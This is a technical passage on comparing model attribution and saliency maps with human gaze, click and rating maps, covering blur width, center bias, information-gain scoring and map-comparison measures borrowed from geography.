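The same formula holds for a pattern as smooth as noise blurred with width $\ell$. A blur of σ = 10 preserves 96 percent of the variance in a pattern with $\ell$ = 50 and 8 percent in one with $\ell$ = 3. If a model and a person agree only about small details, such as the eyes in a face, this blur removes nearly all of the agreement.

### Where the noise in gradient maps comes from

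Much of the fine-grained variation in gradient maps comes from the network's architecture. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) measured the share of each map's variation that was fine-grained, averaged across 1,000 images. This share was highest for gradient-based methods, lowest for methods that perturb the input, and in between for Grad-CAM.

They traced the grain to max-pooling and striding, two ways convolutional networks shrink their grids. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block of cells. When the gradient passes back through the network, the cell that held this value receives all of the block's gradient, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. Average-pooling divides the gradient equally among the cells. In ResNet-50, the grain jumped at each max-pooling step, even in an untrained copy of the network, and replacing max-pooling with average-pooling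 reduced it. In VGG16, moving the pooling window one cell at a time instead of two also reduced the grain, but moving it four cells at a time made little difference.

Muzellec and colleagues then filtered out the fine-grained part of the gradient. For each pair of network and attribution method, they chose the cutoff that gave the best faithfulness score, defined as the insertion score minus the deletion score. They evaluated the results on 1,280 other images. The table shows faithfulness before and after filtering.

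| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 → 0.35 | −0.02 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.10 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |

Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its score on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, is the only score in the table that fell.

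These gains can't be explained by the faithfulness score favoring smooth maps, because it slightly favors grainy ones. When Muzellec and colleagues scored random maps, a single smooth spot got −0.018 and the same pixels scattered over the image got 0.041. The deletion test alone favors grainy maps more strongly. Scattered random pixels scored 0.138 on it, where lower is better, almost matching the 0.127 of real gradient maps.

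Filtering can therefore make a map describe the network more accurately as well as match human maps more closely. It worked best on the gradient itself, before the attribution method turned it into a map. For SmoothGrad, filtering the gradient raised faithfulness to 0.37, while filtering the finished maps raised it only to 0.32. Filtering finished maps is closer to what researchers do when they blur maps for a comparison.

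### Why one blur width does not suit every network

The best cutoff varied with the network and the attribution method, and filtering generally helped the vision transformer less than ResNet-50. Using a single blur width for every network can therefore favor some architectures.

Suppose two networks both have a true correlation of 0.6 with people, and each network's maps contain noise with nine times the variance of the signal. In the first network, the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. In the second, it comes in blotches with $\ell$ = 4, as it might if it came from a deeper layer, where each cell covers many pixels. A blur of σ = 5 removes almost all of the first network's noise but leaves 39 percent of the second's. The observed correlations are then 0.59 and 0.28, although the two networks agree with people equally well.

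Maps enlarged from a coarse grid are already smooth before any blurring. Bilinear interpolation from a 14 by 14 grid to 224 by 224 pixels smooths a map about as much as a Gaussian blur with σ = 6.5 pixels. Enlarging Qwen's 8 by 8 grid to 256 by 256 is equivalent to σ = 13. Blurring such maps by a few more pixels hardly changes them, but the same blur can triple the score of a grainy gradient map.

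A researcher could choose a separate blur width for each network by faithfulness, as Muzellec and colleagues did. Because this choice uses no human maps, it cannot directly favor widths that make a network's maps more similar to them.

### How blur brings out a shared center

Center bias is a broad pattern, so it survives blurring better than most image-specific detail. The example below assumes the following:

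- The model's map is 4 percent center pattern, 16 percent image-specific pattern and 80 percent pixel noise, by variance.
- The human map is 20 percent center pattern and 80 percent image-specific pattern.
- The center pattern is the same in both maps and has $\ell$ = 50. The image-specific patterns have $\ell$ = 10 and correlate at 0.5.

The table gives the expected correlations when both maps receive the same blur. These values don't account for the edges of the frame, which matter most in the last row.

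| Blur width σ | Model | Center-only baseline | Model on mismatched images | Matched minus mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 40 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.14 |

The model's score rises with each increase in σ in the table. From σ = 0 to σ = 5, it rises mainly because blurring removes noise. Above σ = 5, it rises because the image-specific patterns fade, leaving the shared center. At σ = 40, the model scores 0.86, barely more than a map that ignores the image. The last column peaks near σ = 5, where most of the noise is gone but most of the image-specific pattern remains.

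Removing the center map by partial correlation would give a correlation of 0.20 without blur and about 0.5 in all the other rows. Wide blur would still make that estimate much less precise, because the image-specific patterns in a 224 by 224 frame are equivalent to about 65 independent locations at σ = 5 but only about five at σ = 40.

Blur can create a center bias that neither map had. Some software treats everything outside the image as zero, so averages near the border include those zeros and come out too low. Two flat maps would both become plateaus that fall off toward the edges, and they would correlate perfectly. Dividing each blurred map by a map of ones blurred the same way corrects this.

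Spearman correlation is especially sensitive to blur when maps are zero almost everywhere, as click and gaze maps often are. The zeros are tied before blurring. Blurring gives each background pixel a tiny value that depends on its distance from the nearest peak, and the correlation then depends on how these values rank. Suppose each map is 224 by 224 pixels and has one Gaussian spot with σ = 10 pixels, centered 15 pixels left of the middle in one map and 15 pixels right of it in the other. The Pearson correlation is only 0.08 because the spots barely overlap, but the Spearman correlation is about 0.75 because pixels far from one spot are usually far from the other. The Spearman correlation is lower if the software cuts off the Gaussian's tails, since pixels beyond the cutoff stay tied.

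### Tuning the blur for each model

Langlois and colleagues found that attribution methods differed greatly in smoothness and tried to remove this difference from their comparison. They shrank the maps to 100 by 100 pixels. For each combination of network and attribution method, they tried blur widths from 0 to 30 pixels and kept the one that gave the highest average correlation with the human maps of their 25 images. A width of 30 pixels is very large for a map of this size, equivalent to 67 pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

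The highest correlation, 0.71, was between AlexNet maps made using guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad and a weighted sum of the human maps from all six tasks. The same kind of model map had correlations of only 0.36 to 0.65 with the human maps for individual tasks.

Noise in the separate human maps might account for part of that difference. Langlois and colleagues consider this but doubt it, because the maps differed systematically between tasks and were fairly reliable, with split-half reliabilities from 0.63 to 0.92. Noise at those levels would lower a correlation of 0.71 to between 0.56 and 0.68, so it doesn't explain the lowest scores. Summing the maps across tasks also strengthens whatever they have in common, which could include a center bias.

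Tuning the blur can inflate the score, just as picking the best of several layers can. To check for this, Langlois and colleagues randomly split the images into groups of 12 and 13, tuned the blur on one group and measured the correlation on the other. Over 100 splits, the correlation for AlexNet's map averaged 0.711 on the tuning images and 0.710 on the held-out images, and the ranking of the methods hardly changed.

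That result rules out serious overfitting to particular images, as expected when only one number is tuned, but a shared center bias could still inflate the score. If a wide blur raises the score on 12 images by bringing out center bias, it will do the same on the other 13. However, the worst maps stayed near zero even at their best blur width. A center-only map with its own tuned blur would show how much of the 0.71 a fixed pattern could reach. The closest comparison in the paper is with GBVS, which did about as well as the network maps but is strongly center-biased.

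Langlois and colleagues also tested whether the maps marked useful parts of the image. They showed 3,600 people grayscale pictures for a fifth of a second each. A mask made from a network's map hid about half of each picture, and participants chose the best description from a list. For all three attribution methods, participants recognized pictures better with the correct mask than with a mask from another picture. With correct masks, they did best when the mask came from the method whose maps were most like the human ones.

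However, the incorrect masks were a biased comparison. Langlois and colleagues rotated each one at random and kept it only if its correlation with the correct mask was below 0.4. When the correct mask revealed the middle of the picture, this rule tended to reject rotated masks that also revealed the middle. Correct masks could therefore owe some of their advantage to showing the middle, where the subject usually is. Comparing them with a centered mask that revealed an equal area would test this.

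A second experiment, which used human maps to mask pictures for the networks, controlled better for center bias. Each picture appeared with its own mask and with the masks of all 24 other pictures, so the incorrect masks also had the usual center bias. For every kind of human map, networks were more likely to keep their original classification with the correct mask. Langlois and colleagues also tested each picture separately and found a significant effect for five of the 25.

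The second experiment is good evidence that human maps contain image-specific information that networks can use. Neither experiment shows how much of the 0.71 comes from that information rather than from blur and a shared center. They also don't show that a network relies on the regions in its attribution map, since a region can be sufficient for recognition even if the network doesn't normally use it.

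### Testing maps by behavior instead of similarity

Masking can also replace the similarity score. In *MAPS*, Muzellec, Kashef Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) kept only the pixels with the highest attribution values and turned the rest gray. They then tested whether the images people found easy or hard in full were also easy or hard when masked. Fifty-six people saw masked versions of 40 images for a tenth of a second each and chose which of two objects they had seen.

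Accuracy alone is a poor test of such a mask. When the team removed the background and left only the object, people were right 93 percent of the time, but their accuracy on individual images correlated only 0.38 with their accuracy on the full pictures. With masks made from ConvNeXt's gradients, averaged over noisy copies of the image, people were right at least 84 percent of the time even when only 5 percent of the pixels showed, and the same correlation was at least 0.40 at every mask size.

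The team compared these masks with masks from Bubbles, an older technique that shows people random patches of an image over many trials to find which ones help them. Bubbles needed about 36,000 trials for the 40 images. The network masks led to higher accuracy, but their advantage in matching people's pattern of easy and hard images was not significant (p = 0.07).

This method needs no blur width and no correlation between pixels, but its results can still depend on the grain of the map. The top 5 percent of pixels in a grainy map can be scattered over a whole object, while those in a smooth map may form a single patch. People might recognize an object from scattered pixels even if the network's choice of pixels was not especially good. Muzellec and colleagues partially controlled for this by testing masks from a second attribution method, deconvolution. A better control would use masks with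 the same grain in the wrong places, such as masks from other images.

The percentage of pixels shown, like blur width, has to be chosen. Before testing people, the team checked the method on pairs of networks. If an attribution method gave two networks similar maps, the networks should also have behaved similarly on the masked images. For each network, the team ranked 12 attribution methods by map similarity and by behavioral similarity, correlated the two rankings at 12 percentages, and reported the highest correlation, 0.70 for ResNet-50. If the 12 correlations were independent and there were no real relationship, the highest would still average about 0.49. Neighboring percentages give similar results, so the inflation is smaller than this, but 0.70 is still weaker evidence than it would be if the percentage had been fixed in advance.

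### Choosing blur by comparison with scattered gaze

Another option is to choose the blur width from human data alone. In *Attention, not scale, drives human-AI alignment in multimodal language prediction*, Kewenig, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) used webcams to record where 200 people looked during six-second film clips as they judged how well each clip predicted an upcoming word. The team divided each clip into 15 segments and compared the gaze maps with attention maps from two vision-language models, CLIP and BLIP.

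They kept only the highest values in the models' maps, then blurred both the model and human maps. To choose the blur width σ, they randomly redistributed the values in the human maps and picked the σ at which the real maps differed most from the randomized ones. They chose σ this way to avoid biasing the later comparison with the models.

The procedure prevents researchers from tuning σ to a particular model. But scattered values, like shuffled pixels, are neither smooth nor center-biased, so the procedure rewards any clustering of gaze, including in the center. It does not choose the σ that best distinguishes gaze on one clip from gaze on another.

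The result also depends on how one measures the difference, which Kewenig and colleagues do not define. Suppose that it is the difference in variance between the two blurred maps. If the real map has hills of width $\ell$, the formula for the remaining variance gives

$$\sigma_{\text{best}}\approx\sqrt{0.28\,\ell}$$

or about 5 pixels for hills 100 pixels wide. If the measure is instead the ratio of the two variances, it keeps growing with σ, and the widest blur always wins. Five pixels would be much too narrow for these recordings, since the webcams were typically off by 100 to 150 pixels. A blur much narrower than the tracker's error treats false precision as real.

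The best BLIP layer had an average Spearman correlation of 0.27 with human gaze, compared with 0.23 for CLIP and 0.32 between pairs of people. All three numbers could change with σ, because both sets of maps had large flat regions before blurring, and Spearman is most sensitive to blur in such regions. BLIP may also have benefited from center bias. In clips where the models' attention did not match gaze, BLIP and people both favored the middle of the frame, while CLIP favored the periphery. But BLIP predicted gaze better than a center-bias map, by an average of 0.89 bits per fixation, so center bias is probably not the whole explanation.

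The procedure would be more useful if researchers divided the viewers into two groups and chose the σ that maximizes the groups' agreement on the same clip minus their agreement on different clips. This still uses no model data, and because center bias raises both kinds of agreement, it no longer determines the choice by itself.

### The modifiable areal unit problem

Geographers have dealt with a similar difficulty since the 1930s. Two quantities, such as income and illness, can correlate weakly across neighborhoods and strongly across counties, even though the data describe the same people. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem, because the result depends on units that the analyst could have chosen differently.

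A strip of eight pixels shows how large the effect can be:

$$P=(4,0,5,1,6,2,7,3)\qquad Q=(0,4,1,5,2,6,3,7)$$

The correlation between the two maps is −0.52. Averaging the pixels in pairs turns both maps into (2, 3, 4, 5), which raises the correlation to 1. Both numbers are correct because the maps rise together from left to right, but within each pair, the pixel with the higher value in one map has the lower value in the other.

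Geographers distinguish this effect of size from the effect of where the boundaries fall. Gaussian blur has only the size effect because it treats every position alike, while reducing a map to a coarse grid has both. If a dog's face falls inside one cell of an 8 by 8 grid, that cell gets a high value, but if the face lies where four cells meet, each gets about a quarter of that value. Moving the picture by half a cell could then change the score even though the model and the person still mark the same face. Researchers can check for this by shifting the grid and computing the score again.

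No set of units is right for every purpose, so geographers recommend repeating an analysis with several sets. They also warn that someone can design units to maximize a particular result. Tuning σ to maximize a similarity score carries the same danger.

### Plotting the score against blur width

For attribution maps, the equivalent is to plot the similarity score against the blur width σ instead of reporting it at one width. The plot needs at least three curves: the model on matched images, the center-only baseline, and the model on mismatched images. A fourth curve for agreement between two groups of people shows which widths preserve the details that people agree on.

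All the curves should use the same human maps with the same blur. The horizontal axis should give σ as a share of the image's width, so readers can compare studies with different resolutions. This σ should include any blur the maps already had. Two Gaussian blurs combine as $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$, so adding 20 pixels of blur to a gaze map that already has 35 gives about 40, not 55.

If the score for matched maps rises with blur width while the score for mismatched maps stays flat, blur is probably removing noise. If both scores rise together, blur is bringing out a pattern common to all the images. The ClickMe scores of 0.58 for matched maps and 0.18 for mismatched maps come from a single blur width, and the difference between them could be larger or smaller at another.

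Researchers who need a single score can fix σ in advance, based on the error of the eye tracker or the size of the brush, or choose it on separate images. If they tune σ on the images they report, they should also tune it for the center-only baseline, and again each time they reassign the human maps to estimate chance. Otherwise the real score benefits from tuning that the chance scores did not receive.

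The curves matter most when researchers rank models. If one network scores higher at every reasonable blur width, the ranking does not depend on the choice of blur. If the curves cross, one network may match people better on details and the other on the general region, and a single ranking would hide that difference.

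## Scores that fit center bias and blur explicitly

Plotting a score against blur width shows how much the score depends on the blur, but the researcher still has to choose a width. Eye-movement researchers often avoid this choice by treating a map as a probability distribution over where people will look and fitting the blur and center bias to gaze data. They then score the map by the probability it assigns to the observed fixations.

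### Log-likelihood and information gain

Let $p(x\mid I)$ be the probability that a map assigns to a fixation on pixel $x$ of image $I$, so that the values over the whole image add up to 1. The log-likelihood of a map is the average of $\log_2 p$ over all $N$ fixations. Information gain is the difference between the map's log-likelihood and that of a center-only baseline $p_0$:

$$\mathrm{IG}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[\log_2 p(x_n\mid I_n)-\log_2 p_0(x_n)\big]$$

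The unit is bits per fixation. A gain of 1 bit means the fixations are, on geometric average, twice as probable under the map as under the baseline.

Suppose an image consists of four cells in a row, and people fixate the cells 2, 5, 1 and 0 times.

| Map | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Log-likelihood | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −2.00 | −0.19 |
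| Center-only | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | −1.81 | 0 |
| Model A | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | −1.50 | 0.31 |
| Model B | 1/64 | 31/32 | 1/128 | 1/128 | −2.40 | −0.59 |

For model A, the log-likelihood is (2 × (−2) + 5 × (−1) + 1 × (−3))/8 = −1.5. Models A and B rank the cells in the same order, so they have the same Spearman correlation and the same AUC. Model B does worse than the center-only baseline because it puts almost all its probability on one cell, and three of the eight fixations fell elsewhere.

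The best possible map for these eight fixations gives each cell its actual share of them. Its information gain is 0.51 bits, so model A captures 61 percent of the possible gain. But this ceiling is too high for predicting new viewers, because the map is fitted to the same fixations it is scored on. If one new viewer looked at cell 4, which has a probability of zero in this map, the log-likelihood would be minus infinity.

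### Fitting each model before comparing it

Most saliency models were not designed to produce probabilities. In *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014), Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge converted each model's map $S$ into a distribution with three fitted parts:

$$p(x\mid I)\;\propto\;f\big((G_\sigma * S)(x)\big)\cdot c\big(d(x)\big)$$

- **Blur.** $G_\sigma * S$ is the map after a Gaussian blur of width σ, which compensates for predictions that are too precise.
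- **Nonlinearity.** The function $f$ never decreases, so it can change how peaked the map is but can't reverse the order of two pixels. It consists of straight segments between 20 points.
- **Center bias.** The function $c$ depends only on $d(x)$, the distance from the middle of the image. It has 12 points, plus a parameter that lets the pattern be wider than it is tall.

Kümmerer and colleagues chose the values that gave each model the highest log-likelihood, using the same values for every image. They tested the models on 463 photographs from MIT1003, a collection with gaze recordings from 15 people.

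A center-only baseline, made from fixations on the other images, scored 0.89 bits per fixation above a uniform map. The best model, an early deep-learning system called eDN, scored 1.29. The human ceiling, which predicted each viewer's fixations from those of the other viewers, was 2.1. eDN's gain over the baseline was therefore 34 percent of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. Without the fitted center bias, many of the older models scored below the baseline.

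The 34 percent depends on how one estimates the ceiling. When the ceiling included each viewer's own fixations, it rose and the model's share fell to 22 percent. Kümmerer and colleagues thought the true value lay between the two. On a second collection, made of random crops without the photographer's framing, GBVS was the best model, also at 22 percent.

Fitting also removed most of the disagreement between scores. Kümmerer and colleagues rescaled several scores so that the center-only baseline was 0 and the human ceiling was 1. The scores ranked the models inconsistently on the original maps, but they all correlated strongly with information gain on the fitted maps. *Information-theoretic model comparison unifies saliency metrics* (2015), by the same team, attributes the inconsistency mainly to different definitions of a saliency map, such as whether it should include center bias.

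### Where the one-third figure stands now

The figure is out of date. *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge, 2025) describes a network trained on five gaze datasets, using image features from two large pretrained models. On the MIT300 benchmark, the network's information gain is 1.25 bits, or 94 percent of the human ceiling of 1.32 bits.

On MIT1003, the source of the 2014 photographs, the network gains 1.24 bits. The ceiling is 1.21 bits when calculated without the viewer being predicted and 1.83 when calculated with everyone. The network reaches 102 percent of the first ceiling and 68 percent of the second, compared with 34 and 22 percent for eDN. The two studies used different subsets of the images and built the ceiling somewhat differently, but these differences can't account for such a large change.

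The network can score above 100 percent because the lower ceiling is too low. That ceiling relies on blurred fixations from a small group, while the network has learned from thousands of other images. Gaze prediction remains unsolved, since the network still makes obvious mistakes, such as underestimating how much people look at abstract drawings. Kümmerer and colleagues suggest combining networks with human data to get a better ceiling.

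### Each score has its own best map

A good probability distribution still does not give the best result on every score. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017), in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, worked out which map a model should submit for each score if its predicted distribution is correct:

- **Information gain and NSS.** The best map is the distribution itself.
- **Pearson correlation.** The best map is approximately the distribution blurred with the same Gaussian as the human maps, because that is what the human maps will look like on average.
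- **AUC.** Any map that ranks the pixels in the same order as the distribution is equally good.
- **Shuffled AUC.** The best map is the distribution divided by the center bias.

They tested this on MIT1003 with DeepGaze II, a deep network that predicts gaze. All four maps in the table come from the same predictions. "Equalized" means the values are spread evenly over their range without changing their order.

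| Map | Pearson | NSS | AUC | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred distribution | 0.81 | 2.33 | 0.881 | 0.722 |
| Distribution | 0.73 | 2.49 | 0.884 | 0.737 |
| Distribution, equalized | 0.54 | 1.33 | 0.884 | 0.737 |
| Distribution divided by center bias, equalized | 0.37 | 1.01 | 0.792 | 0.778 |

The choice of map can affect a score more than a large difference between models does. AIM, the older model based on low-level features, has an information gain of 0.27 bits, compared with 0.98 for DeepGaze II. But AIM's blurred distribution has a Pearson correlation of 0.61, higher than that of either of DeepGaze II's equalized maps. When every model used the right map for each score, six of the seven scores ranked the six models identically, and the seventh only swapped two that were nearly tied.

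The conflict is small for some pairs of scores. For example, the blurred distribution is best for correlation and loses only 0.003 on AUC. But shuffled AUC conflicts much more with the other scores. The MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark now derives a separate map for each score when a model supplies probabilities, but it scores ordinary saliency maps as submitted.

### What each score penalizes

Bylinskii and colleagues tested several scores on MIT300, using simple maps and deliberately damaged ones. Their center map was a Gaussian stretched to the shape of the image.

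| Map | Pearson | NSS | AUC | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | −1.24 |
| Human map of another image | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | −6.90 |
| Center map | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0 |
| One viewer's map | 0.53 | 1.65 | 0.80 | −8.49 |
| Human map, a quarter of its high pixels set to zero | 0.85 | 2.66 | 0.85 | −1.78 |
| Human map, intact | 1.00 | 3.29 | 0.92 | 2.50 |

The centered Gaussian is a weaker baseline than the average human map, so using it makes every model's information gain look larger. By the same square-root rule as for ClickMe, the average human map would correlate at about $\sqrt{0.20}$ = 0.45 with individual maps, compared with 0.38 for the Gaussian. *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* also shows that a centered Gaussian often misses much of the structure in average gaze.

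The large negative gains occur because one viewer's map is nearly empty in places where other people look, and information gain treats a zero as zero probability that anyone will look there. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, the software adds a tiny constant, $2^{-52}$, so a single fixation on an empty pixel can subtract about 30 bits. The −8.49 therefore depends heavily on an arbitrary constant. Mixing a small uniform component into the map would raise the score greatly.

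Bylinskii and colleagues also varied the width and position of an artificial map. A score called similarity, which adds up the smaller of the two maps' values at each pixel, was the most sensitive to a mismatch in blur. Most scores ignore distance once two maps no longer overlap, so a near miss counts the same as a distant one. The exception is the earth mover's distance, which measures how much of one map has to move, and how far, to produce the other. But when people looked at two separate places, the earth mover's distance gave a better score to a map with one spot between them, where nobody had looked.

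Blur and displacement also interact. Suppose that people's fixations form a Gaussian spot of width $s$, and that the model's spot is off by a distance $d$. If the frame is much larger than the spots, the log-likelihood is highest when the model's blur width satisfies

$$\sigma^2=s^2+\frac{d^2}{2}$$

With $s$ = 35 pixels and $d$ = 70, the best width is about 61 pixels. Widening the model's spot also raises the correlation, from 0.37 when both spots have a width of 35 pixels to 0.54 when the model's is 70. A large fitted blur can therefore mean that the model's map is noisy, but it can also mean that the map marks the wrong place nearby.

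### Differences between gaze collections

Even a model trained on gaze data transfers poorly from one collection to another. When Kümmerer and colleagues trained their 2025 network on one of the five collections and tested it on another, it lost more than 40 percent of its information gain. When they trained it on four collections and tested it on the fifth, 58 percent of that loss remained.

They then gave each collection fewer than 20 parameters of its own. Ten set the weight of fine and coarse versions of the image, two to five describe the center bias, and the other three set the strength of that bias, the width of the blur and how strongly gaze concentrates on the most salient places. All collections shared the other 26,460 trained parameters. Fitting only the small set to a new collection raised the average information gain from 0.77 to 0.97 bits, which closed 76 percent of the remaining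 gap to a network trained on all five collections, at 1.03 bits.

Center bias and the scale weights contributed most. The blur width made little difference on average but mattered for two of the collections. Fitting the parameters on five to ten images was enough to do better than average parameters, and about 50 images gave nearly the full benefit.

This result is a reason for caution when comparing raw similarity scores across studies. Two groups of people may look at much the same things but produce maps with different center biases and spreads because the studies used different screens, viewing times or photographs. A model's score could then differ between the studies even if the model agrees equally well with both groups about the content of the images.

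### Converting attribution maps

Researchers already apply eye-movement scores to attribution maps. *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023) uses them to compare maps from ordinary convolutional networks with those from ProtoPNet, which matches image parts to learned prototypes. But information gain requires a probability distribution, and an attribution map isn't one. Its values may be negative, and a pixel with twice the value of another may not attract twice as many fixations. In Grad-CAM, a zero means only that there was no net evidence in favor of the class.

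Dividing an attribution map by its sum produces a distribution that still depends on the map's arbitrary scale. Squaring every value first, for example, would keep the pixels in the same order but change the distribution. The researcher therefore needs to fit a nonlinearity, a center bias and a blur, as in the 2014 study, and add a small uniform component to avoid zeros. Gradient maps may also need rescaling within each image before this fit, because gradient size can vary widely between images.

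Fitting changes the question from how similar the maps are to how well people's gaze can be predicted from the model's map. Three properties of the original map no longer count against it:

- **Sharpness.** The captioning models that Christian and colleagues tested with LSTMs had nearly uniform attention. The nonlinearity could stretch those small differences into sharp peaks, hiding the fact that the models hardly favored any region.
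- **Center bias.** Every model receives the human center bias, whether or not it had one. This is appropriate for testing agreement about image content but not for testing whether the model shares people's preference for the middle.
- **Precision.** The blur can hide a consistent error in position. A network that always marks a dog's chest could still predict gaze on its face fairly well.

Publishing the fitted curves and blur width along with the score would show how much each map had to change.

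A fair baseline is the same center-bias function fitted without the map. On the images used for fitting, a model can't score below this baseline, because a flat nonlinearity removes the map and leaves only the center bias. Even random maps would usually show a small gain on those images, so the researcher has to measure the gain on images not used for fitting.

### Clicks and ratings

The formula for information gain treats each fixation as one draw from a distribution over pixels. A map that marks both a dog's head and its tail has to divide its probability between them. In ClickMe, though, a player can paint both, and painting one does not rule out the other. A more suitable model gives each pixel its own probability $\pi_i$ of being painted, with no requirement that these add up to 1. If $k_i$ of $m$ players painted pixel $i$, the log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

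$$\sum_i\big[k_i\log_2\pi_i+(m-k_i)\log_2(1-\pi_i)\big]$$

The center-only baseline is then the share of players who painted each pixel, averaged over other images.

This formula treats pixels as independent, but one touch of the brush covers a whole square and each stroke continues from the last, so the total number of bits exaggerates the evidence. Fixations also depend on one another, though less strongly. In the 2014 study, adding people's tendency to look near their previous fixation raised the center-only baseline from 0.89 to 1.30 bits, slightly more than eDN scored without that addition. For both kinds of data, as for correlations, the remedy is to use one score per image.

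Mouse data can also differ from gaze in its overall pattern. SALICON is a large collection that approximates gaze with mouse movements recorded online. In *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias*, a network trained without SALICON and given average parameters from the gaze collections scored −0.03 bits on it, slightly worse than the center-only baseline. Fitting these few parameters to SALICON raised the score to 0.26, close to the 0.31 from full training. Parameters fitted to gaze should therefore not be reused for clicks.

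Ratings need yet another formula, because each patch receives a grade instead of a count. If the ratings scatter around a linear function of the model's map and the center map, with Gaussian errors of equal size, the information gain per rating is

$$-\tfrac12\log_2\!\big(1-r_{PQ\cdot C}^2\big)$$

where $r_{PQ\cdot C}$ is the partial correlation between the model's map and the ratings, controlling for the center map. A partial correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 0.21 bits per rating. For this kind of data, information gain and partial correlation rank models identically, as long as the partial correlations are positive. A negative one would produce the same gain as a positive one of equal size, so the researcher should require the map's coefficient to be positive, just as the nonlinearity for gaze can never decrease.

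## Map-comparison measures from geography

Geographers also compare maps of the same place. For example, they compare a forest map made from satellite images with a ground survey, or a simulated city with the real one. Two forest maps can disagree about how much forest there is, where it is, or both. Some measures separate these errors, and others give partial credit to features that are slightly out of place. Most of these measures require categorical maps, so using them on attribution maps requires a threshold that turns each map into a mask of marked and unmarked pixels.

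### How much and where

A pixel that people marked and the model did not is a miss, and one that only the model marked is a false alarm. Pontius and Millones (2011), in *Death to Kappa*, recommended summarizing these errors with two numbers. Quantity disagreement is the difference in how much the two maps mark, and allocation disagreement is whatever difference remains, which concerns where they mark it. For $M$ misses and $F$ false alarms among $n$ pixels, the formulas are

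$$\text{quantity}=\frac{|F-M|}{n},\qquad \text{allocation}=\frac{2\min(F,M)}{n}$$

Quantity disagreement and allocation disagreement add up to the share of pixels on which the masks differ. Moving a marked pixel from the location of a false alarm to that of a miss corrects two errors, so allocation disagreement includes twice the smaller of the false-alarm and miss counts. Quantity disagreement covers the errors left over after pairing false alarms with misses.

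The two pairs of masks below have almost the same IoU. All other entries are percentages of the image.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human mask | 20 | 20 |
| Model mask | 10 | 20 |
| Overlap | 8 | 10.7 |
| Misses | 12 | 9.3 |
| False alarms | 2 | 9.3 |
| Quantity disagreement | 10 | 0 |
| Allocation disagreement | 4 | 18.6 |
| IoU | 0.364 | 0.365 |

In pair 1, the model marks half as much as people do, but most of what it marks is inside the human mask. In pair 2, it marks as much as people do, but nearly half of that is outside the human mask. The size difference also limits the IoU of pair 1, which could not exceed 10/20 = 0.5 even if the model's whole mask lay inside the human one.

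With attribution maps, quantity disagreement depends on the threshold. A forest covers a definite number of hectares, but an attribution map has no natural unit, so saying that the model's map marks half as much as the human's means only that half as many pixels passed the threshold. If a researcher keeps the top 20 percent of pixels in both maps, quantity disagreement is zero and only allocation disagreement can remain.

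Matching the mask sizes can change the conclusion about pair 1, which had an IoU of 0.364. If the researcher lowers the model's threshold until its mask also covers 20 percent of the image, the extra 10 percent could all fall inside the human mask, which would raise IoU to 18/22 = 0.82, or all fall outside it, which would lower IoU to 8/32 = 0.25.

The total operating characteristic is a plot that shows hits, misses and false alarms at every threshold. In *Best Practices for Classification Accuracy Metrics*, Pontius prefers it to the ROC curve. It suits comparisons where the human map is a mask and the model's map is continuous. The researcher can read off the counts at the threshold where the model's region is the same size as the mask, and see whether people also marked the model's next-highest pixels.

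Overlap scores without the quantity part can favor maps that mark too much. In *A Comparative Assessment of Global Building and Settlement Datasets*, Balogun, Gevaert and colleagues (2026) tested satellite-based maps against building outlines from 135 places. They used the F1 score, which for two masks is twice the overlap divided by the sum of their sizes. On a 100-meter grid, WSF Tracker had the highest F1, 0.904, although it put the built-up area at 2.8 times the true building area. It maps whole settlements, and on that grid a cell counted as built-up if buildings covered at least 0.2 percent of it. On a 10-meter grid, a different product led with an F1 of 0.680.

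A lenient threshold could similarly raise the overlap score of an attribution map enlarged from a coarse grid. Reporting both kinds of disagreement next to the overlap makes this effect visible. *Spatial Heterogeneity-Aware Multi-Hazard Susceptibility and Risk Mapping at Regional Scale* (2026) reports all three for maps of flood and landslide risk.

### Coverage scores and the Pointing Game

Researchers at MIT arrived at a similar split for attribution maps in their 2022 method Shared Interest, which uses IoU and two coverage scores. Ground truth coverage is the share of the human mask that the model also marks, and saliency coverage is the share of the model's mask that lies inside the human one. Pair 1 has a ground truth coverage of 40 percent and a saliency coverage of 80 percent, while both are 53.5 percent for pair 2. The two scores are equal whenever the masks are the same size, so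 a gap between them indicates quantity disagreement.

Coverage is usually the better choice for small regions, because quantity and allocation disagreement are shares of the whole image. Two masks that each cover 1 percent of the image and do not overlap disagree on only 2 percent of the pixels, but both coverage scores are zero. Neither approach corrects for chance. If the two masks are unrelated and at least one of them is equally likely to fall anywhere, the average saliency coverage equals the human mask's share of the image, which is 20 percent in both pairs.

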